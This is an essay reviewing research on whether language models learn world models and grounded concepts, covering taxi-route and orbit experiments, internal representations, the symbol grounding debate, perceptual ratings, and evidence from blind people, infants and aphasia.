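The best-known evidence against world models of this kind comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes and a third from random walks.

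All three models seemed to have learned the city's street map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest path for 97% of the pairs of places in a test it had not trained on. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time, which counts as having a map by the standard of the Othello probes.

The researchers then used a more demanding test, which checked whether the models treated two routes as equivalent when both reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after either route. The model trained on random walks treated such routes as equivalent only about half the time, and the others did so 10% of the time or less. The test resembles LOGI's requirement that the senses treat a tilted pawn as the same pawn.

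They also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors in individual turns.

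The faulty map made the models' routes less reliable after detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was far more robust and still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

The same paper finds a similar weakness in language models that solve seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The statements in each puzzle together narrow down who can sit where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement. But two different sets of statements can leave the same arrangements open, and a consistent solver would then accept the same further statements after either set. On this test, where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and the other models scored between 0.08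 and 0.53. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the result shows that correct answers can be poor evidence of how a model reached them.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, replied to the taxi study by examining the inside of the random-walk model, where they found a direction for almost every intersection. They then changed the taxi's position inside the network to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach it. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

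To look for streets, the researchers activated the direction representing one intersection, gave the model a turn, and recorded which other direction grew the most. That direction represented the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The model also represents which way the destination lies, which the researchers call a goal compass. Without it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

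They attribute the failures to superposition. The model represents 4,516 intersections with overlapping directions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. At that angle, activating one also activates the other about two-thirds as strongly. This rarely matters when the signal for the taxi's real position is strong. But the signal weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its goal, which almost never happens in training. The model may then represent the taxi's position incorrectly and make a turn that would be legal only somewhere else.

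This explanation also accounts for the test with two routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model had the right intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including 94 that failed the test. They argue that the model went wrong later, because the rides it had to continue were so unusual.

The reply makes a good case that the random-walk model has an internal map and sometimes loses track of its position on it. It is a weaker defense of the models trained on shortest routes, which broke down after far fewer detours. Ordinary writing is probably more like purposeful trips than random ones. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games kept predicting legal moves after unexpected ones, while a network trained on championship games failed immediately. Text that people wrote for a purpose may leave out many cases a learner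 needs to form a general concept.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits also acquires the concept of force. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, so that it would predict the force in the remaining cases.

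The model predicted the forces badly. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for an equation to fit a set of numbers was run on the model's predictions for five different samples of solar systems, and it found five different laws, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the real masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time, so the examples contained enough information.

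They ran a smaller test on three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, with no hint that the numbers were forces, and most of its guesses for the remaining values were poor. This is weak evidence that the models lacked the concept of force, since they might have explained gravity well if asked. But they didn't recognise force in the unlabelled data, and LOGI expects a concept to make such recognition possible.

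Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, training networks that had learned the game on new tasks that depend on the board. The networks often treated two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. One network trained to report the whole board made mistakes, but the boards it got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers think the networks had learned only enough about the board to predict the next move. They cite an earlier analysis that described Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb.

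Some of their own results are more favorable to the networks. On a new task, judging whether the board had more black or white discs, a transformer trained from scratch was right 75% of the time, while one first trained to predict moves was right 96% of the time. Learning the game had therefore given the second transformer something it could reuse, even if that wasn't a complete representation of the board.

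Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model. It represents intersections that allow the same turns with similar directions, so its errors are less serious when it confuses two of them. Whether such groups are concepts depends on what a concept is for. "Places where you can turn north or east" is a poor substitute for a map, but it is a reusable category that the model formed because it was useful for the task. Yudkowsky's microtasks also relied on a system forming concepts because they are useful for a task.

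Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explain the missing force more specifically. The 2025 model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in its input showed that position 3,500 was next to position 3,501. The model learned the order of the positions only roughly in training, and a model that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

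Researchers gave a transformer a planet's coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to its training data so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could use. When it could use 100, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the model almost perfectly, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described it. When it could use only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly. The model that used ellipses made better predictions, so predicting well did not require learning about force.

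But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't show that the model used the force to make its predictions. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more than that, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would find the concept of force without such help. Still, it shows that the 2025 result reflected how the researchers had set up the problem as well as the abilities of transformers.

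### How representations form in training

The orbit model's coordinates had the same problem as Yudkowsky's G0025, since each one began as a label with no connection to any other. Liu and colleagues measured how well training restores the order in a simpler case, a point that moves back and forth along a line. They used linear probes and a score called R², which is 1 when the probe recovers every position exactly. With V different labels and D training tokens, the remaining error was approximately

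1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The model can recover the order of the renamed symbols, but if the number of labels doubles, it needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The formula behind this estimate comes from very small models, and the improvement slowed when the researchers used much more data.

LOGI requires that a mind be able to learn its concepts with a feasible amount of computation. The orbit model trained on 20 billion tokens over several days and still had only a rough map of the positions. Othello-GPT needed millions of games. Such training is feasible for a laboratory, but it is far more than the short course of lessons Yudkowsky imagined for teaching an AI the number five.

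Researchers know less about the order in which representations form. Beckmann and colleagues followed one taxi model through training and found that it learned which turns were legal, and the direction of its goal, before it could locate itself precisely. Its representations of intersections also became more organised by legal turns as training went on. Under LOGI, reliable perception of position would come first and decisions about where to go later. One small model can't show that language models develop this way, but it shows that a network can learn to act sensibly before it has a good representation of where it is.

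### Does the layered order reappear inside the network?

Developers didn't design LOGI's levels into language models, but the trained networks have something that looks like them. Gurnee and colleagues found three regions in their models, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. In the sensory region, roughly the first third of the layers, the directions they had identified carried little meaning. In the workspace region, in the middle, the active directions corresponded to abstract concepts that often stayed active over several words. In the motor region, the last few layers, the active directions mostly corresponded to the next token. The term "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

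They tested the boundary between the first two regions with artificial inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they followed the last word with a mixture of the numbers representing two countries. In the early layers, the network's activity changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity settled on one country or the other. This resembles the step in LOGI from a continuous signal to a category, although here the signal is a word and the category is what the word refers to.

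The middle region is also partly independent of the language in use. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" became active before the model answered in Chinese. When they replaced those directions with the ones for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long" instead. LOGI describes a speaker moving from concepts to words in roughly this way.

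Language models also have rough counterparts to thoughts and deliberation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model represented 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A model can also write out its reasoning, using each step as input for the next, much as one thought leads to another in LOGI's deliberation.

Language models do some of their reasoning in the steps they write out. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active of their directions across many of the network's middle layers, the model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. The text was apparently storing some of the intermediate results. Yudkowsky, by contrast, regarded the sentences in our heads as the surface of thought and expected an AI to do without them.

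After the same treatment, the model could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, and its predictions on most ordinary text changed little. But with the strongest version of the treatment, it failed almost completely at questions like the one about the spider's legs. So a good deal of fluent writing doesn't depend on the representations that look most like LOGI's thoughts. This gives some support to the suspicion that fluent language came early because it needs less understanding than anyone had supposed. However, the treatment left in place more than 90% of the variation in the network's activity, which may also contain concepts.

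Language models resemble LOGI least in how their levels came about. Developers train every layer at the same time instead of following LOGI's order, and at first the only goal is to predict words. The middle layers acquired their abstract content because it helped with prediction. This counts against the claim that engineers must build the lower levels before language, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a capable mind needs something like those levels.

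The method may also exaggerate how closely the model's concepts match words. Gurnee and colleagues defined each direction by its tendency to make the model output a particular token, so they could find only concepts with one-token names. They would miss a concept that a model uses but has no word for, such as Othello-GPT's distinction between the current player's discs and the opponent's.

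## What do concepts lack when they are learned without the senses?

A language model can use a representation of spiders to work out how many legs they have and still have no connection with actual spiders. Such a connection is usually called grounding, which is whatever ties a symbol or representation to the things it is about, rather than to other symbols. Someone who thinks concepts come from the senses can therefore accept the results of every experiment on the insides of language models and reply that the categories found there are not concepts because they are ungrounded. The strength of this reply depends on what grounding does for a mind and how far text can do the same.

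### The dictionary and the octopus

LOGI borrowed the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary from Stevan Harnad, who used it to illustrate what he named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the problem as how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. It points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at programs built from hand-written symbols. The philosopher John Searle's earlier Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, was an argument against neural networks as well.

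Harnad also proposed a solution to the problem, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. In his account, the senses first produce "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches the sense organs. The mind then reduces these to "categorical" representations, which sort the inputs into kinds. These ground a basic set of symbols, and language can build the rest by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

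So even Harnad believed that most words need no sensory experience of their own. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, found that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others. The dispute about language models is largely about whether they need sensory experience for that 1%.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually can predict B's reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

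Small talk goes well because replies like B's earlier ones are good enough. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but it can send the kind of praise B gave to earlier inventions, and A may not notice anything wrong. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Nothing in the old messages resembles this, so the octopus can't help.

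The bear example no longer predicts how language models behave. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible ones. Chatbots have an advantage over the octopus, which had overheard only two people, because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing, including advice about bears and discussions of this story.

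Bender and Koller have a second argument that doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. By that definition, A supplies all the meaning in the octopus's messages even when they are helpful, so a chatbot's good advice can't refute the argument.

Bender and Koller did allow that some text carries some grounding. They thought a system trained only on program code couldn't learn what the programs do, but might learn some of it if the code came with tests that state what each program should output. Ordinary writing also contains many reports of what happened when somebody did something, though it is less clear whether they would count those as grounding.

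### Does a word need contact with what it names?

One answer to the octopus argument is that meaning is mostly not reference. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) imagine countries whose postage stamps are made of clear glass, are too small to see, exist only online, or are larger than a house. We would recognise all of these as stamps by how they relate to letters, payment and delivery, not by how they look. Similarly, much of what "force" means in physics comes from its relation to mass and acceleration in F = ma. In this view, called conceptual role theory, a model has already learned part of what "stamp" means if it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that someone can deliver them.

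*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally requires a system to be sensitive to how concepts combine and what follows from them, so it isn't enough for similar words to have similar representations. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" inside a model and getting the answer "six legs" is better evidence, because the change affects what the model concludes.

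*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the conceptual-role theory even for the word "and", where it seems most plausible because a few rules of inference seem to give the word's whole meaning. The paper argues that words have meaning only if whatever produces them has the right kind of intentions, which language models lack. If so, a model isn't a genuine speaker, but it could still have learned from text how conjunction works and be able to reason with it. The concept-before-language view is about this kind of learning and reasoning. A more serious difficulty is that conceptual roles suit "stamp" and "justice" better than "red". Someone could know everything that follows from an object being red and still be unable to pick out a red object.

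Another answer is that words must refer, but not every speaker needs contact with the things their words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other speakers of his language could tell. Likewise, we can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argue that words refer because of their history, and that the words in the training text have the right history, so the words of a model that learned from that text may refer to the same things.

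This is a good reply to the argument that a system given only strings of symbols can't refer to anything. It also supports the reply to Newman that a text's history helps determine what the text is about. But inherited reference does very little for the system that has it. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms but didn't help him find one. A program that prints words according to a table of counts also uses words with the right history, so defenders of this reply have to explain what else a system needs before its words refer.

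Mollo and Millière think the debate has confused five kinds of grounding. A representation might be tied to a thing in the world, to perception and action, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that Harnad's problem concerns only the first, referential grounding, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A system needs a representation that carries information about something, and a history that gave the representation that function.

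Mollo and Millière think a language model can be grounded without senses. They find this most plausible for models that developers have trained further on human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers. Raters prefer true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on what people tend to write. Their best case therefore relies on feedback added after the training on text.

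In a 2022 survey conducted before ChatGPT's release and described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggests treating the role of grounding as an empirical question. If a text-only model's concepts differ measurably from those of a system with senses, the difference shows what grounding contributes, and if they don't, there is little reason to think grounding matters.

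### How much colour, sound and taste is in text?

Colour was an early test because scientists have measured how people perceive it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared how text-only models represent colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. The two arrangements matched well above chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. Some of this difference between colours came from how people use the words, such as which other words often accompany them.

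*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) extended the test to nearly a million colours and their descriptions. Simple colour words still matched the colour space, but more abstract or subjective descriptions matched it much less closely.

These studies compare arrangements, and a model could have the right arrangement without being able to apply any of the words. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could apply them. They drew small grids in text, each with one square marked, and gave models a few examples labelled with words such as "left". They then tested the models on related words that weren't in the examples, such as "right". For colours, they replaced the grids with the three numbers that specify how much red, green and blue a screen should show.

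The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply words that the examples had left out. To check that it wasn't repeating associations from its training text, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that every label was wrong by the same amount. GPT-3 did much better with these labels than with ones assigned at random. We would expect this if it had learned how the concepts relate to one another and needed only a few examples to map them all onto the world.

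That result fits Harnad's picture surprisingly well. He thought that a small number of grounded symbols could support all the others, and GPT-3 behaved as though it had learned the others first, from text. This order of learning is the reverse of LOGI's, and the number of examples is small. However, the "world" in this experiment was made of text and numbers, so GPT-3 had to connect one code with another, which is easier than connecting a word with light.

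In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were and compared the answers with people's judgments of pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The models' answers correlated with people's in all six areas, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that represents how notes an octave apart sound alike. Marjieh and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains, because a better learner might extract more.

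The result for colour is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers described each colour with a web design code that gives the amounts of red, green and blue to mix. A program could estimate how similar two colours are by comparing the numbers in their codes. Taste is a better example, since the word "sour" contains no such measurements.

### Where the models' ratings differ from people's

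In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words on the same 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easy it is to imagine. The other eleven measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

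The models included two trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) write in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that the models matched people's ratings best on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory scales and least well on the action scales.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives detailed rank correlations for the two GPT models. A correlation of 1 means the model ranked the words in the same order as people did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

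| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| **Median, non-sensory scales** | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| **Median, sensory and action scales** | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Because people disagree with one another, the researchers also compared the models with individual raters. On most of the emotional scales, GPT-3.5 agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. It didn't reach that standard for any of the senses. GPT-4 reached it for sight, touch, taste and the body's inner state, and for actions with the hand and arm, but not for the remaining senses or body parts.

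The ratings support the view that something is missing from text, or at least that GPT-3.5 hadn't learned it from text. But a poor match with human ratings doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. The scales measure how people experience things, and a model could have the concept of kicking and still misjudge how strongly people associate "football" with their feet as opposed to their eyes. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites evidence that models do substantially better after further training on some of the human ratings. That training may have supplied missing knowledge about the senses, or it may only have taught the models how people use the scale.

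### Do images close the gap?

Xu and colleagues thought images explained much of GPT-4's improvement. GPT-4 tended to improve more on scales that people's ratings linked more closely to sight, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. The correlation was weaker when the researchers used links to another sense instead.

OpenAI had published little about how GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5, so images may not explain all of the improvement. Text surely contains enough information to tell that a hamburger is easier to picture than justice, so GPT-3.5's score of 0.26 for ease of imagining suggests that it also had trouble with the task itself. GPT-4 caught up with people on taste too, although taste has little to do with sight in the human ratings. Marjieh and colleagues found that training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage in judging visual similarity.

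Later comparisons also do not support the idea that images are enough. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models gave more human-like ratings, but that GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound. All of the models' ratings still differed more from people's ratings than people's ratings differed from one another.

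*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024) used sentences that imply how something looks. For example, if someone hammers a nail into a wall, the nail must be horizontal. Models trained on images and text were sensitive to the colours and shapes that sentences implied, but not to size or orientation.

In the most recent test, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models for their own associations with abstract words such as "justice". In the first experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 words, and repeated the task ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. The researchers then compared the mix of categories for each word with the mix in people's answers.

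The best model correlated with people at 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were about 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

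But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of the same categories, and amplifying them made a model list more properties of the matching kind. So the models had much of the information people get from their senses and feelings, but they didn't use it the way people do unless asked.

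This gap may not come from a lack of senses. The leading models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had learned from images as well as text and still showed it. Developers also train chatbots to give clear, informative answers, which might lead the chatbots to define "justice" when a person would mention anger. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from the effect of lacking senses.

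Some researchers think that adding images to a language model gets the order wrong. Yann LeCun has long argued that machines should first learn how the world works from video and action. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a network, without any text, to predict missing parts of scenes in more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, the network could control robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, and it moved objects to a target in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. The researchers also connected the video network to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about video. This is close to LOGI's order, except that the language model had already learned from text. The results show that this route can work, but nobody has used it to build a system with the general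 conversational ability of models that began with text.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind offer a human comparison, since they must learn most of what they know about colour from other people. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked twenty people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

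The exception is surprising, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but they can't infer in the same way that an elephant is grey.

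Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019) that people might also learn from patterns in language that nobody states outright. They found that similarities between the word vectors for the animals' names helped to predict how people judged the animals' shape and texture. Kim and colleagues answered that inference is key both for people and for programs that learn word vectors.

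The two explanations can be combined. "Bat" appears with some of the same words as the names of other mammals, so a learner could work out from word patterns that bats are mammals and then infer that they have fur. Either way, language carries much more information about appearance than its explicit descriptions contain.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both judged two bananas or two stop signs more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. The blind participants lacked some facts about colour but understood what it is for and what it depends on.

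This counts strongly against the idea that we need to see colours to have a useful concept of them. It also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that we know red excludes green because we have seen both. But it doesn't show that a mind can do without senses altogether. People born blind can feel an object's shape and texture and move their bodies through space. They may understand colour by comparing it with properties they can perceive, which a text-only model can't do.

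People also need far less language than models like GPT-3 do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Even if text can replace experience, it may do so very inefficiently. The senses would then affect how fast a mind learns more than what it can eventually learn.

### Is text itself a sense?

Since LOGI allowed senses for a Go board and for program code, a defender could say that language models have a sense for text. Yudkowsky's conditions for a sense require more than receiving tokens, but a language model meets a surprising number of them.

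In the mailing-list post *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that a system for code comparable to the visual cortex would have to notice low-level, then mid-level, then high-level features, without any particular goal. LOGI adds that a sense should recognise the same thing in different forms and work in reverse to produce an image. Language models build up from tokens to more abstract features. Some of those features respond to the same idea in several languages, and amplifying one changes the text the model writes.

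Yudkowsky also warned programmers to distrust any supposed sense for code that could analyse every possible program equally well. Beyond the light receptors, human vision works only on the kinds of scenes that occur in nature, because it exploits their regularities. Language models are specialised in the same way and have no advantage in predicting random strings of tokens.

The harder question is what a sense for text would perceive. An AI with a sense for billiard balls would form concepts of billiard balls, so an AI with a sense for text should form concepts of commas, rhymes and legal contracts. A defender can reply that our eyes receive only light, yet we see chairs. LOGI says that natural senses devote most of their complexity to reconstructing the world that produced the signal, and a language model could use text in the same way.

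The colour experiments suggest that this happens up to a point. But the light reflected from a chair depends on the chair, regardless of what anyone thinks, while a sentence about a chair also depends on what the writer believed and found worth mentioning. Text describes unicorns as readily as horses and rarely mentions that a room has a floor. Someone who doubts what they see can also move their head or pick the object up, but a model in training can't have the writer check again.

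So text can reasonably be considered a sense, though an indirect and unreliable one. Counting it as one would preserve the idea that every mind needs senses, but the concept-before-language view would lose most of its interest. LOGI used the need for senses to explain why machines couldn't get by on symbols alone, and that explanation would fail if a long enough series of symbols counted as sensory experience.

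### What a model can do with what it has learned

LOGI's four grades of binding range from matching the world to inventing ways to change it. We can use them to compare concepts in a way that doesn't depend on how we define a sense. The results depend on how far a model's training has gone, so we start with a model that has only learned to predict text.

Such a model has sensory bindings to many things outside text. For example, its representations of colours correspond to how colours look. Yudkowsky warned that this kind of correspondence may exist only in the observer's mind, which is why experiments that change a representation and alter the model's answers are valuable. The model also has indirect predictive bindings. If the training text describes someone dropping a glass on a stone floor, the next few words probably describe it breaking. Training therefore tests the model's predictions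 against what happened, but only through somebody's account of it.

This training involves no decisions. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so training doesn't show what the model's own choices would have led to. The model can still be useful for making decisions. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn and colleagues at Google connected PaLM, a text-only model, to a robot with a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. PaLM estimated which skill would help with a request, and a separate system that had learned from the robot's experience estimated which skills were likely to succeed at that moment. In a mock kitchen, the combined system chose a suitable plan for 84% of the requests, and the robot successfully carried out the plan for 74% of the requests.

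Text was enough to suggest that a sponge helps with a spilled drink, but not to show whether one was within reach. PaLM helped make the crucial link between the idea of a sponge and an actual sponge, which neither system could make alone.

A manipulative binding is more demanding. LOGI notes that a mind can try every option when there are only twenty, but not when an action has many parts that can vary separately, as a written program does. Text-only models can write working programs and plans that a person could follow. Whether this gives them a manipulative binding depends on whether such a binding also requires them to discover that a plan has failed and repair it. Without tools, they need someone else to carry out the plan and report back.

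The agents of 2026 can do much of this for themselves. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run programs, search the web or operate a computer, and that receives the results before deciding what to do next. When an agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the mistake, it has a manipulative binding to the program by any reasonable standard. A program is also one of the few things a model can receive whole as text, so the agent is working with the program itself rather than a description of it.

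This ability doesn't come from text alone, because developers also give agents a lot of practice through reinforcement learning. During that practice, the results depend on what the agent does, and the octopus had no such feedback.

But practice of this sort also relies on what the model learned from text. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a repair takes ten of them, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. A network that chose tokens at random would practically never find a repair that worked, so training would have no successes to strengthen. A model that has learned from text starts with plausible attempts. In this case, the model first learns concepts from words and then corrects them through contact with the world.

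An agent's contact with the world is also uneven. It can order a hamburger on a website, notice that the payment failed, and try another card. It can plan for the hamburger's arrival and deal with the restaurant if the order is late. But if all its information comes as text, it has to rely on someone else's report that what arrived was a hamburger.

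## Are a model's concepts borrowed from people who had them first?

During training, every text-only model is like an agent that has to trust what a restaurant says about its hamburger. All the model's information about hamburgers comes from people who could see, touch and taste them. Defenders of the concept-before-language view can therefore accept that language models have concepts and reply that people had those concepts first.

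People formed the concept of a hamburger by handling and eating hamburgers. They then named it and wrote millions of sentences in which the name appears near "hot", "bun" and "lunch", because that is what hamburgers are like. A model that trains on those sentences recovers a concept that people had already formed. The model starts with words, but concepts still come before words if we include the people who wrote its training text. A language model would then not be a counterexample to the concept-before-language view.

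The reply combines the claim that people's concepts came before their words with an inference about machines. Psychologists have tested the claim, and it holds much better for some concepts than for others.

### What infants know before they speak

Infants can't say what they think, so many experiments measure how long they look at things. A baby who has seen many examples of one kind tends to look longer at something that seems different. In 1993 the psychologists Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed three- and four-month-olds a series of photographs of cats. The infants then looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, so they had sorted the animals into kinds long before they could name either. A sceptic could still attribute this to the visual system, as Yudkowsky did with infants' knowledge that objects persist.

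Number is harder to explain that way. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that six-month-olds could tell 8 objects from 16 but not 8 from 12, after controlling for other differences between the displays. The infants' sense of number is therefore approximate and depends on the ratio between the two quantities. *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009) found that newborns matched displays of 4 to 18 objects with sequences of sounds by number. Newborns thus already have a rough ability to connect number across sight and hearing. LOGI complained that a counter built for billiard balls would lack this kind of ability and miss events that reached an AI through two different senses.

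These results are good evidence that some concepts, or something close to them, come before words. They give less support to the reply's other claim, that people form their concepts through perception and action. A newborn has had almost no visual experience from which to form a concept of number, so evolution may have supplied that concept.

The early concepts are also very general. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) write that infants can keep track of only about three objects at a time. Even after months of visual experience, infants have no specific systems for reasoning about foods, such as hamburgers, or artifacts, such as chairs. Children form those categories later, usually while also hearing names for them.

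### Reasoning after the loss of language

People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to produce and understand language, often because of a stroke. If thinking depended on language, they should also have lost most of their ability to think. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that some people reason well with very little language, while others speak fluently but reason poorly.

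Arithmetic is a striking example because it seems to depend so much on symbols. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with grammar. The men could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered and solve problems with brackets.

According to Medical Xpress (2024), Fedorenko and her co-authors conclude that language is a powerful tool for transmitting knowledge, and that it reflects the sophistication of human thought but does not give rise to it. This is nearly enough to support the reply that models borrow their concepts from people, since it would make text a record of concepts that people acquired by other means.

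But a stroke shows what adults can do without language, not how they learned to do it. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic as children, when they could understand their teachers. People might need words to acquire a concept but not to use it afterwards. Aphasia is therefore strong evidence against the idea that we think in sentences, but much weaker evidence that concepts come before language.

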